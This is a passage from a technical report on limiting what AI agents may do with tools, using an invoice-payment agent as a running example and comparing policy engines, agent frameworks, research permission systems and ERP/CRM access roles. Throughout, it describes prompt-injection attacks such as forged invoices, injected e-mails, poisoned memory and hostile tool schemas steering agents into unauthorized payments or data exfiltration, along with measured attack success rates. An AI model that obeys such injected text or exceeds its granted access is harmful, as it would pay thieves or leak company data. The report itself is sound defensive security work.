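A company can avoid the problem more reliably by not offering the administrator tool during routine work. AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, automates part of this. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway lists only the tools that its rules could allow, so the model doesn't learn that the others exist. *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a practitioner's post, recommends the same approach. If the agent occasionally needs the administrator tool, the permission layer can hold those calls for approval, or software can generate a separate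 list for each task.

### An allowed tool with harmful arguments

A short list doesn't help with the arguments. Assume the invoice agent pays through a tool called `create_payment(supplier, bank_account, amount, invoice)`. It takes the same four arguments as the `prepare_payment` tool above but sends the money as soon as the permission layer allows the call. A rule for this tool might be:

```
inv = ERP record of the invoice named in the call
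sup = ERP record of the supplier on that invoice

allow create_payment if all of these are true:
    inv.status    = "matched"
    supplier      = inv.supplier
    bank_account  = sup.bank_account
    amount        > 0
    amount        ≤ inv.open_balance
    amount        ≤ 5000
otherwise refuse
```

The open balance is what the company still owes on the invoice, which is €4,200 here. The supplier check prevents the agent from combining one supplier's invoice with another supplier's name. Three calls produce these results:

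| Call | Invoice matched? | Account on record? | Within open balance? | Within €5,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,200 to the recorded account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| €4,200 to a changed account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| €42,000 to the recorded account | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

A tool list would allow all three calls. A schema check would too, because each call has a well-formed account number and a numeric amount. The second call could come from a forged invoice and the third from a misplaced decimal point, but the rule doesn't need to identify either cause.

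The rule will also refuse the payment if the supplier really has changed banks and nobody has updated its record. That delays a legitimate payment, but a person should confirm a change of bank details anyway.

Mellafe Zuvic tested how often 27 models would propose a call like the second one when injected text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, the kind companies might use for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheaper models, attempted it every time, while the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. The size of the gap is uncertain because one author wrote all the scenarios and the group averages have no confidence intervals.

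The way a rule is written can affect what it blocks. Mellafe Zuvic built an experimental permission layer called ScopeGate, and an early version let through an amount of NaN, the value programs use for "not a number". Every ordinary size comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than €5,000 lets NaN through. A rule that allows only amounts up to €5,000, like the one above, stops it.

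A rule that checks each payment against the invoice's open balance can still let an agent pay the same invoice twice in one day if the ERP system updates balances only overnight. ScopeGate addresses repeats by requiring an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a request it has already processed. The key must come from trusted software, not the model. Limiting the total paid per day also requires keeping a running total, which this rule doesn't do.

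Rules about arguments are also harder to review than a list of tools. According to the practitioner's post, an auditor can look up what a role may do in a list, but has to work through combinations of values to review conditional rules. A company with hundreds of tools will want to reserve detailed rules for those that move money, change records or send data outside the company.

### How a policy engine evaluates a rule

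Developers can write the rule directly into the payment tool's code or give it to a policy engine, which is software that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then applies that decision. Two open-source engines are Cedar, which AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent (OPA), which is not an AI agent despite its name.

A request in Cedar has four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context. AWS shows how its gateway builds one from a call to a refund tool. Applied to the invoice agent, the process would be:

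1. The gateway takes the clerk's identity from the verified access token and makes the clerk the principal.
2. It takes the action, `create_payment`, from the name of the tool.
3. It enters itself as the resource.
4. It copies the supplier, bank account, amount and invoice number from the tool call into the context.
5. Cedar compares the request with every rule and returns allow or deny.

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. The payment limit, modelled on a refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* and with the amount in whole euros, could look like this:

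```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"create_payment", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the company also needs a rule permitting payments. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, Cedar denies the request, whatever the order of the rules. So a developer who later adds a broad permission for one department can't accidentally lift the €5,000 limit.

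The Cedar policy language has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so decisions are quick and other software can analyse the rules mathematically. In an AWS example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an administrator narrows the exception to orders above 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through. The analysis reports that the new rule is more permissive.

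AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in ordinary language, which a model translates into Cedar. Software then checks the result for mistakes, such as a rule that allows everything or one that can never apply. Those checks would not catch a limit of €50,000 where the administrator meant €5,000, because both limits are valid. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in the policy would exclude this method. A less strict company could let the model draft the rule and have a person approve the final text.

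### Where the facts come from

The Cedar request above describes the agent's proposed action, but doesn't include the open balance or the bank account on the supplier's record. The engine doesn't look these up. According to Cedar's documentation, the application must gather all the relevant information and supply it with the request.

OPA can get outside facts in several ways. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes taking them from the user's token, where they stay unchanged until the user logs in again. The application can also add them to the request, or OPA can fetch them while it makes the decision. AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* notes that fetching keeps the data current but makes each decision slower and dependent on the source being available. Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* warns that OPA may still reuse an earlier reply instead of sending the same request again.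 If a clerk has just corrected a supplier's account, OPA might then compare the payment with the old one.

Some products restrict the available facts much further. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary access rules in AgentCore Gateway can use only the call's arguments and the caller's identity information, so they can enforce the €5,000 limit but can't look up a supplier or an open balance. The gateway can also run the company's own code before or after each call, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). That code could make the comparison with the ERP records.

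The rule can't rely on the agent to supply the missing fact, even though the agent has just read the supplier's record. Suppose the tool took one more argument, `account_on_record`, and the rule compared it with the account to be paid. A model that has followed a forged invoice could put the same fraudulent account in both places, and the rule would allow the payment because both numbers came from the model.

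The same weakness is harder to spot in one of AWS's sample rules, which refuses refunds for orders more than 90 days old based on an order date in the tool call. AWS explains in the same article that the model supplies a call's arguments. If the model gives last week's date for a year-old order, the rule allows the refund, and it goes through unless the refund tool checks the date itself.

The €5,000 limit doesn't have this problem, although the amount also comes from the model. The rule checks the same amount that the tool will pay, so the model can't understate it without making a smaller payment. An order date only describes a past event, and a false one doesn't change the size of the refund. A company can therefore check proposed amounts and destinations directly, but it should look up facts about existing orders, balances and approvals in its own records.

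The invoice number needs some care because the permission layer uses it to look up the record for a payment. If injected text gets the model to name a different matched invoice, the rule will check the payment against that invoice. The company might then pay the wrong invoice early, but this is a much smaller error than paying a thief, because the money can still go only to that supplier's recorded account and can't exceed what the company owes.

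Facts from the ERP system are independent of the model only if the agent can't edit them. An agent with permission to update supplier records could change a supplier's bank account and then send a payment to it, and each call would pass its own check. The administrator tool from the earlier example would give the invoice agent that ability.

The permission layer also needs a rule for when it can't obtain a fact. ScopeGate refuses the call whenever its own check produces an error. The invoice agent therefore can't make payments while the ERP system is down, but if the call were allowed, the agent would pay without knowing whether the account is correct.

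### What three agent frameworks check by default

Companies often build agents with a framework, a software library that gives the model its tool definitions and runs the calls the model returns. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers limit the available tools. By default, however, none of them checks the arguments in each call against an authorization policy before the tool runs, though a developer might reasonably expect the framework to check them.

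In LangChain, the software finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments and then runs it. Developers can attach functions that are notified of a call, but the values these functions return don't reliably stop it. Developers can also require human approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model and doesn't raise a security alert.

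Developers can restrict Stripe's toolkit in two ways beyond the schema, by listing the permitted actions and by using an API key that works only for certain Stripe functions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

Mellafe Zuvic also showed why a list of allowed tools is not enough, using a fixed tool call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment service and changed the account. ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account wasn't on the merchant's approved list. A companion test with LlamaIndex produced the same unauthorized change.

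In further tests, ScopeGate stopped 48 prepared attempts to evade its rules, including some that used account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters. It also stopped all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. The same person built and tested ScopeGate, so these results show that the approach can work but don't reliably estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

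The audit itself is easier to verify because anyone can inspect the same versions of the code. It is a preprint that covers default settings, so the frameworks may still be able to check arguments, and companies may add those checks themselves. Shah and Kathrotia cite it as evidence that framework defaults lag behind the controls researchers have proposed. Newer versions may differ, so a company should have its own agent attempt a forbidden test payment and see whether anything stops it.

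### Framework, gateway or target system

The company can put the missing check in the agent framework, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the system that carries out the payment.

| Place | What it can see | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The clerk's task, the current step and earlier calls | A script or another agent that uses the same credential |
| Gateway | The tool, the arguments and the caller's token, for every connected agent | A direct connection to the payment service, or a tool that runs locally |
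| Target system | Its own current records and past transactions, but often only a service account as the caller | Another route to the same money or data, such as the bank's website or a direct database connection |

The framework has the most information about the work in progress. It can refuse a payment while the agent is still matching the invoice, which the gateway and the payment system can't do unless the host program sends them the current step. The check can be very fast. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 22.1 microseconds to check and record an action in their own software, not including the time to look up a supplier in another system. But if another team builds a second payment agent on a different framework, that team has to write the rule again.

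A gateway lets the company maintain one rule for many agents. AWS made its gateway's policy feature generally available in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes it as a way for security teams to change rules without editing the agents' code. The rules apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. If the invoice agent also has the payment service's API key in its settings, it can connect to the service directly, and so can anyone who steals the key. To prevent this, the company can give the key only to the gateway and configure the payment service to reject other connections.

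Checks in the target system cover scripts, agents and people, as long as they use its normal interface. But the target system may lack some of the facts a check needs. An outside payment provider can enforce a limit of €5,000 but has no access to the company's purchase orders. The ERP system has the invoices and supplier records, but can't identify the clerk who asked for the payment if the agent uses a shared service account.

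For the invoice agent, the company could use the framework to restrict the payment tool to the right step, enforce the €5,000 limit in the gateway, and have the ERP system check the account and open balance before releasing the payment. A program that can reach the ERP system without the gateway would still bypass the limit, so the company may want to enforce it in both places. It then has to keep the two limits consistent. If it lowers the limit to €3,000 in the gateway but not in the ERP system, a program with a direct connection can still pay €4,200.

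## Can permissions be derived from the user's task?

The payment rule in the previous section allows any matched invoice up to €5,000, whoever the supplier is. If a clerk asks the agent to pay one supplier, the rule still lets it pay all the others. The company could write a narrower rule, but it would need a new one for almost every request.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difficulty with e-mail. An agent asked to update Alice needs permission to send e-mail. If the agent is instead asked to summarise unread messages, the same permission gives an attacker a way to send the inbox to a stranger.

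*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a company's general limits from what a user has asked for. A spending limit of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100. Several research systems try to derive the tighter limit from the user's task. In Conseca, an early system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a model writes a policy from the task and other trusted information. Four later systems (PAuth, ToolFence, Progent and Conleash) use a language model to interpret the task or the tool call, and conventional software to compare the two.

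### Working out the exact call

PAuth treats a specific request as permission for exactly the calls needed to carry it out. The user signs the text of the request, and every server involved receives a copy. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000.

1. A language model on Chase's server translates the request into a short program. It has no access to web pages or e-mails.
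2. Conventional software extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer. The result is a natural-language slice, which describes the call Chase should expect. Chase never runs the program itself.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed envelope, a data structure that records the value and the call that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature and compares the call with its slice.

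In simplified form, the slice is:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

Chase confirms that the $1,200 balance is more than $1,000, calculates a quarter of it and accepts the $300 transfer. If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to another recipient, Chase asks the user about that particular payment instead of accepting it. The agent can't make up a false balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

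This puts the check in the system that moves the money, but each server has to support PAuth and receives the full text of the request. For services that don't support PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and makes the check for them.

### Fixing the source of each value

ToolFence, which Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe, makes its checks in software between the agent and its tools. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model converts the user's request into capabilities. Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect it has and how many times the agent may use it. It also specifies where the value of each argument may come from:

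- the user's request, or a trusted record that the company's software fixes before the task starts
- a particular field in the output of a particular tool, called during this task
- anywhere, if the argument has no bearing on security.

When the agent proposes a call, conventional software allows it only if four conditions hold:

stage ∧ tool and effect ∧ argument sources ∧ (remaining uses > 0)

A tool call is allowed only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match a capability, each sensitive value comes from its permitted source, and the capability has uses left. Li, Cao and Xiao model this as a Petri net, a diagram of a workflow in which a step can happen only when the required tokens are in place. A permission is one of these tokens. Tool output enters the net as data and can never become a permission, whatever it contains.

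When the agent needs a tool that no capability covers, a second isolated model checks whether the user's request requires it. If the second model approves, ToolFence adds a limited capability, and the agent has to propose the call again.

### Letting permissions shrink but not grow

Progent also starts with rules that a model drafts from the user's request, and it blocks any call they don't cover. It then revises the rules as the agent learns more. After each call, the model decides whether the rules might need updating. It doesn't have access to the call's result at this point, so injected text in the result can't influence the decision. If an update might be needed, the model receives the result and drafts new rules.

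A solver, which is a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change that only narrows the agent's permissions applies at once. Any other change could allow a call that the old policy blocked, so it needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. For example, suppose an agent is allowed to post to Slack and then finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". A new rule that limits posts to that name takes effect without approval. If an injected e-mail causes the model to add a tool for sending mail, the solver detects the wider permission and holds it for approval.

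The company can set the system to approve all such requests, refuse them all or send them to a person. The company can also add fixed rules, such as the €5,000 limit, which the generated rules can't override.

### Reusing earlier consent

Conleash derives permissions from what the user has already approved. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that clicking "Always Allow" for a file search in a sales folder also lets the agent search the user's home directory later, because the approval covers the tool and not the folder.

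Conleash classifies each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it, such as reading or deleting it. A new call needs no prompt if an earlier approval is at least as broad in all four respects. Otherwise, the user can choose a scope, such as the file, its folder or the whole project, and the choice becomes a rule. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, which Conleash translates into rules that no approval can override.

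How many decisions a standing rule saves the user depends on the kind of rule they choose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a standing rule telling the agent to ask still leaves every covered action for the user to decide. None of the four properties is an amount of money, which is a further limitation for the invoice company.

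### How the systems performed

Each team tested its own system. The table gives the main result for each.

| System and test | Baseline | Unwanted calls | Legitimate work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth, 100 tasks | An OAuth scope, which accepts changed arguments | Stopped 634 of 634 | 71 tasks needed no prompt; all 100 after rewording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each server |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 21.2% of attacks succeeded | 0.0% succeeded | 64.3% of tasks completed without an attack, down from 66.3% | 10.3 seconds per task, up from 6.3 |
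| Progent, AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% succeeded | Close to the undefended agent | Extra model calls; 6% of rule updates need approval |
| Conleash, 50 recorded sessions | "Always Allow" detected 0 of 291 | Detected 278 of 291 | Task completion not part of the test | About 4.7 seconds per call |

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, with malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. ToolFence and Progent were both tested on it, but with different models and attacks, so their results of 0.0% and 1.0% don't show which is better. Li, Cao and Xiao compared ToolFence with twelve other defences, but not with Progent.

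PAuth's narrower test measured whether servers accept the right calls, not whether an agent finishes its work while under attack. The researchers replayed the correct calls for each task, then issued calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. "Stopped" means that PAuth asked the user, who might still approve the payment.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test that simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider permissions. The solver therefore blocked nothing in that test, and the low rate reflects how well the model drafted the rules. Without updates, the initial rules reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

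ToolFence did worse outside AgentDojo. With the same model, 4.2% of attacks succeeded on a benchmark that includes poisoned memory, and 6.1% succeeded when attackers hid instructions in tool descriptions. On AgentLAB, whose attacks spread instructions over many records, 29.4% succeeded, compared with 76.3% against the undefended agent.

There is clearer evidence for tracking where a tool call's arguments come from, which can stop attacks that a list of allowed tools can't. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed this check from an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

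The test of Conleash favours it, because Li, Khabra and colleagues labelled the 291 unwanted calls using the system's own definition of a boundary. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether a call needs approval, caught only 6 of them. As the researchers acknowledge, auto mode looks for inherently dangerous commands, not for departures from earlier consent. Their abstract gives Conleash's overhead as 8.2 milliseconds, but this covers only the final comparison. Classifying the call with a language model takes another 4.69 seconds, which the researchers expect caching to reduce.

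### Paying one supplier's invoices

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to "pay this month's matched invoices from supplier 1047". ToolFence could turn this request into a capability such as:

```
tool:          create_payment
effect:        financial
supplier:      1047, from the clerk's request
invoice:       from the results of find_invoices
amount:        open balance in the results of find_invoices
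bank_account:  from the result of read_supplier
uses:          2
```

Another capability would allow `find_invoices` to search only for supplier 1047's matched invoices from the current month, with the date coming from the company's own clock. The search returns INV-318 for €4,200 and INV-325 for €1,150. The agent's next calls might then produce these results:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
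|---|---|---|
| Pay INV-318, €4,200, to the recorded account | Allow | Every value has the right source |
| Pay INV-318 to an account printed on the invoice | Refuse | The account isn't from the supplier's record |
| Pay a matched invoice from supplier 1052 | Refuse | The clerk named supplier 1047 |
| Pay INV-290, a matched invoice from last month | Refuse | The search didn't return it |
| Change supplier 1047's bank account | Send to the reviewing model | No capability covers this tool |

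The hand-written rule would have allowed the payments to supplier 1052 and for INV-290 even though the clerk hadn't asked for them, because both invoices are genuine and unpaid.

The capability allows two payments, but the model that wrote it couldn't have known there would be two invoices. With a lower limit, the agent would leave an invoice unpaid. With a higher one, it might pay INV-318 twice, because a simple count doesn't record which invoice each payment was for. ToolFence also compares each argument with its own source, so as Li, Cao and Xiao describe the check, it could accept a payment of €4,200 for INV-325 because both values appear in the search results. The hand-written rule would refuse this payment because €4,200 is more than the company owes on that invoice, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of rule.

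A safer arrangement would have conventional software search the ERP system before the agent starts and create a separate, single-use capability for each invoice, with exact values. Invoices matched later in the day would then need a new request.

PAuth would have trouble with this request for a related reason. Its generated programs can't contain loops, so the model has to write out every repeated step, but the request doesn't specify how many payments to make. The clerk might have to approve a version of the request that lists the invoices.

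### Vague requests

A vague request cannot define precise permissions. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity and excess access are separate problems, because OAuth grants too much access even when a user asks to send Bob exactly $100. They suggest that the agent restate an unclear task with the missing details and ask the user to confirm it.

Their results support only part of this reply. In the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks led to a prompt because they referred to other documents or left out details. One was to update next month's rent payment, but it didn't include the new rent. All 29 passed after the researchers rewrote them precisely. In a company, the agent would instead have to find the missing amount, perhaps in a manipulated document, and the clerk would have to notice if it was wrong.

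A precise request can also contain a false detail. In one of ToolFence's tests, the software wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking where the account number came from couldn't help, because it came from the user. The same would happen if a clerk copied an account number from a forged invoice into the request.

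Prohibitions can be vague too. In a study with 16 people, Conleash enforced 45 of the 48 restrictions they wrote. The three it failed to enforce included "don't touch my photos".

### Needs that appear midway

Some tasks can't be fully specified at the start. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's e-mail says. The agent learns only from the to-do list in the e-mail that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. An attacker's instruction to forward the inbox would arrive the same way.

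In PAuth, if a call depends on a value that a model has to get by interpreting text, the server can't predict that value and asks the user for approval. The agent can instead read the text beforehand and put the value into the request, but the user then has to confirm the new wording.

ToolFence addresses this problem with the reviewing model. On the benchmark with poisoned memory, the Llama agent completed 44.3% of its tasks under attack with the reviewer and 35.8% with fixed permissions alone. It completed 40.1% with no defence, so fixed permissions alone harmed its work more than the attacks did. Adding the reviewer raised the share of successful attacks only slightly, from 4.8% to 5.1%.

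This doesn't hold for longer attacks. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. Li, Cao and Xiao acknowledge that the reviewer may then approve permissions that are too broad, and list this as one reason for the poor results on AgentLAB.

Progent's equivalent is human approval for updates that widen the rules, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden because only 6% of updates need it. But a single task can involve many updates. An agent that updated its rules 20 times during a task would need 1.2 approvals on average, which may be acceptable for a large payment run but not for each of hundreds of small requests a day. The perfect result with manual review also depends on the reviewer continuing to read the approval requests.

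### Mistakes in the generated rules

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and conventional software applies a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. The paper adds that malicious tool results might cause an update that loosens the rules.

The solver addresses the second point if someone reviews the broader rules it holds back. It doesn't address the first, because it compares each policy with the previous one, not with the user's intention. If the first draft lets the agent pay any supplier, every later policy can allow the same without approval. Shi and colleagues offer human review of the first draft for sensitive work. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against the generated rules, mostly because the attacker's tools closely resembled the ones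 the task needed. Handwritten rules reduced this to zero.

Sharma and colleagues argue that errors in PAuth are usually harmless. Servers refuse anything a rule doesn't permit, so a faulty rule will normally just cause an extra prompt. To let an attack through, a faulty rule would have to match the attacker's account and amount by chance. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes, although they describe the tasks as favourable because most were clear and self-contained.

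The argument works for random errors but not for shared misunderstandings. Suppose the server's model interprets "this month's invoices" as all invoices due this month, including some issued last year. An agent that runs on a similar model could easily make the same mistake and, without any attacker or coincidence, request exactly the payments that the faulty rule allows.

The translating model in PAuth also receives tool schemas from every connected server, and a hostile server could try to hide instructions in its schema. ToolFence reduces this risk by using only tool descriptions that the company has reviewed.

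Conleash uses a model both to translate the user's prohibitions and to classify calls. Li, Khabra and colleagues argue that a badly translated prohibition can't authorize a dangerous call, since the check against earlier consent still applies. But that check depends on correct classification, and Conleash missed 13 of the 291 unwanted calls in the recorded sessions. On the researchers' own benchmark, it also failed to block 15 of 356 calls that broke a prohibition. For example, its rule language couldn't distinguish internal from external e-mail addresses, so it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings.

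### Refused calls and unfinished tasks

Tighter permissions are useful only if the agent can still do its job. CaMeL, an earlier defence that runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, also stopped every AgentDojo attack in Li, Cao and Xiao's tests. But it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 66.3% without a defence to 43.1%, and made the agent take almost 13 times as long.

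ToolFence lowered completion rates much less, by between 1.3 and 4.3 percentage points across the four benchmarks with the same model. Li, Cao and Xiao also report that it accepted all 227 legitimate proposals in a separate test, and conclude that the extra security doesn't reduce useful work. The lower completion rates suggest a small reduction, although differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The separate test left out 39 proposals that the researchers classified as errors by the agent's model.

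Conleash made no unnecessary requests in 163 harmless sequences of calls to a single server. Of 40 sequences that involved several servers, 6 contained at least one mistake, usually because the model had classified similar calls differently. This matters for the invoice agent, which uses both the ERP and the payment system for nearly every task.

Wrongly refused calls can also weaken security. Before the Conleash study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts disappear. If the invoice agent keeps stopping at legitimate payments, the finance department will probably ask for a broader permission and get it. The company could first run the generated rules without blocking anything and have a clerk check the calls they would have refused.

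## How are permissions scoped in ERP, CRM and database systems?

Permissions derived from a request still have to fit the access rules of the systems that hold the data. ERP, CRM and database software had such rules long before agents, and vendors now mostly treat an agent as another user. The invoice agent runs under its own account or the clerk's, and the target system checks what that account allows. But these rules were designed for employees, and an account that suits a clerk usually gives an agent more access than it needs.

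### Roles in an ERP system

Dynamics 365 finance and operations, Microsoft's ERP product for larger companies, organizes access in four layers. Microsoft explains that users receive access only through roles, so a user without a role has none.

| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | One object | A table, field or menu item needed to cancel a payment |
| Privilege | One task | Cancel payments |
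| Duty | Part of a business process | Maintain bank transactions |
| Role | A job | Purchasing agent |

Permissions can apply to individual buttons and fields, according to Microsoft's description of the security architecture. The company could therefore let the invoice agent open a supplier's record but not edit the bank account.

A role can also apply to only part of the company's data. Microsoft's *Secure finance and operations apps* explains that administrators can assign a role for all legal entities or only some. An agent whose role covers only the German subsidiary can't pay the French subsidiary's invoices, whatever arguments the model passes to the tool. Administrators can also let a role view records from every accounting period but change only those from the current one.

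To limit access more finely, such as to a single cost centre, developers can write an Extensible Data Security policy. The policy attaches a query to a table, and the users it covers can access only the rows that match it. Microsoft advises using these policies carefully because they can slow the system down or make it harder to use.

The product comes with about 100 standard roles based on jobs. For agents, Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft, and using separate roles for reading and writing. Copying the accounts payable clerk's role for an invoice agent would be quicker, but it would also let the agent cancel payments, which it never has to do. The product's Task recorder can help identify the permissions the agent needs. An employee performs the process once, and the recorder captures the permissions it required.

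### Connecting an agent to Dynamics 365

Agents connect to Dynamics 365 ERP through an MCP server. The first version offered 13 fixed tools. ERP Today's *Microsoft Expands MCP into Dynamic, AI-Ready Foundation for Dynamics 365 ERP* reports that its replacement gives agents access to hundreds of thousands of functions through a small set of general tools. Microsoft divides these into data tools, which create, read, update and delete records; form tools, which open forms, fill in fields and press buttons; and action tools, which run functions developers have written for agents.

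These tools are so general that a list of allowed tools limits an agent very little. An agent that needs `data_update_entities` to mark an invoice as matched could use the same tool to change a supplier's bank account. Form tools are even harder for a gateway to check, because a call to `form_click_control` identifies a button and the gateway must also track which form the agent has open.

The company therefore has to rely mainly on the security role to limit the agent's access. When the agent searches for forms, record types or actions, the server returns only those the agent's role allows, and it rejects calls to anything else. The company can narrow access further with a custom action that prepares one payment and has its own permission. An agent with that permission wouldn't need general write access to payment records.

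By default, the server accepts connections from only two agent platforms, and an administrator has to register any others. This controls which software may connect but doesn't limit what a connected agent may do. The server also blocks access to several administrative forms, including those for assigning roles and setting up segregation of duties. The agent's role should deny access to the underlying records as well, because Microsoft describes this exclusion for forms, and the data tools can reach records without opening a form.

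In a product announcement, Microsoft claims that requiring agents to sign in as a valid user "prevents escalation of privileges". The documented checks support only the narrower claim that an agent can't exceed the role of the account it uses. If that account is shared, the company would still have the confused deputy problem.

### Combining the user's role with the agent's

Business Central, Microsoft's ERP product for smaller companies, has a preview toolkit for building agents. Microsoft says the toolkit applies the intersection rule to every task a user schedules.

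However, when the agent asks for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, who may not be the person who started it. Suppose a junior clerk starts a task, the agent asks which of two suppliers an invoice belongs to, and the finance manager replies. Her reply may give the task access to records the clerk can't open. A company that uses this feature should restrict who may answer an agent's questions, or have the manager start a new task.

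SAP, another large ERP vendor, builds its agents around an assistant called Joule. In a compliance brief, SAP (2026) states that every Joule agent has its own identity and that an agent acting for a user holds only a subset of the user's permissions. In SAP's reference architecture, the Joule assistant first uses the user's role assignments to determine which functions are available, then exchanges the user's access token and calls the application in the user's name.

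The statement in the brief covers only agents that act on a person's behalf. For unattended work, such as matching invoices overnight, the company has to restrict the agent's own account.

SAP also limits how agents may connect to its systems. According to ASUG, an SAP user group, the company's 2026 API policy steers them towards Joule or an MCP gateway, or towards SAP's Business Data Cloud for extracting data. Limiting the routes makes agents easier to monitor but doesn't narrow their permissions.

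### An invoice agent already on the market

Business Central's Payables Agent is a real counterpart to the invoice agent. It reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, identifies the supplier and drafts an invoice for review by an employee called the agent supervisor. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection among the features the agent doesn't support.

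If the agent can't identify the supplier, the supervisor can tell it to create one. The new record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, and the agent has no function for approving suppliers. Microsoft explains that companies usually approve a supplier and its bank account only after phoning the supplier's finance department. A company can check the block in a test system by having the agent create a supplier and then trying to process an invoice from it.

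Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* goes further and claims that the agent "never performs severe or irreversible actions". The documentation partly supports this, since a person must approve each new supplier and each conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. However, the overview says some steps are compulsory only in the public preview and should become optional later. A supervisor might also approve a fraudulent supplier without phoning anyone to check, and the loss would follow from a record the agent created. Microsoft says it tested the agent with malicious invoices but doesn't give the results.

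The agent's identity is also not fully separate from an employee's. The FAQ states that the agent has its own user account and that the system attributes all its actions to that account. But Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* explains that the agent runs as a background task in the context of the employee who activated it. That employee needs full access to the mailbox, so the company has to review their permissions as well as the agent's.

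### Objects, fields and records in a CRM system

Salesforce, the CRM vendor, controls access to types of records, to fields within them and to individual records. Suppose the invoice agent looks up an e-mail address at supplier 1047:

1. **Object permissions** determine whether its account may read, create, edit or delete contacts at all.
2. **Record access** determines which contacts it can reach. Organisation-wide defaults set the starting point, and sharing rules open further records to particular groups.
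3. **Field-level security** determines which parts of the contact come back, such as the name and e-mail address but not the private phone number.

Salesforce describes object permissions, field-level security and sharing rules as the primary controls on an agent's access. It recommends designing them for the agent instead of copying an employee's access. For example, a clerk may need to edit contacts and read notes about past disputes, but an invoice agent doesn't need to do either. Hiding the notes from the agent also keeps any instructions planted in them from reaching the model.

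The account a call runs under depends on how the agent connects. An external agent that uses Salesforce's MCP tools runs as the user who signed in, and the system applies that user's limits as it would in a browser. In Agentforce, Salesforce's own agent product, an agent that employees use while logged in generally runs as the employee, while one that serves customers on a website runs under a dedicated account.

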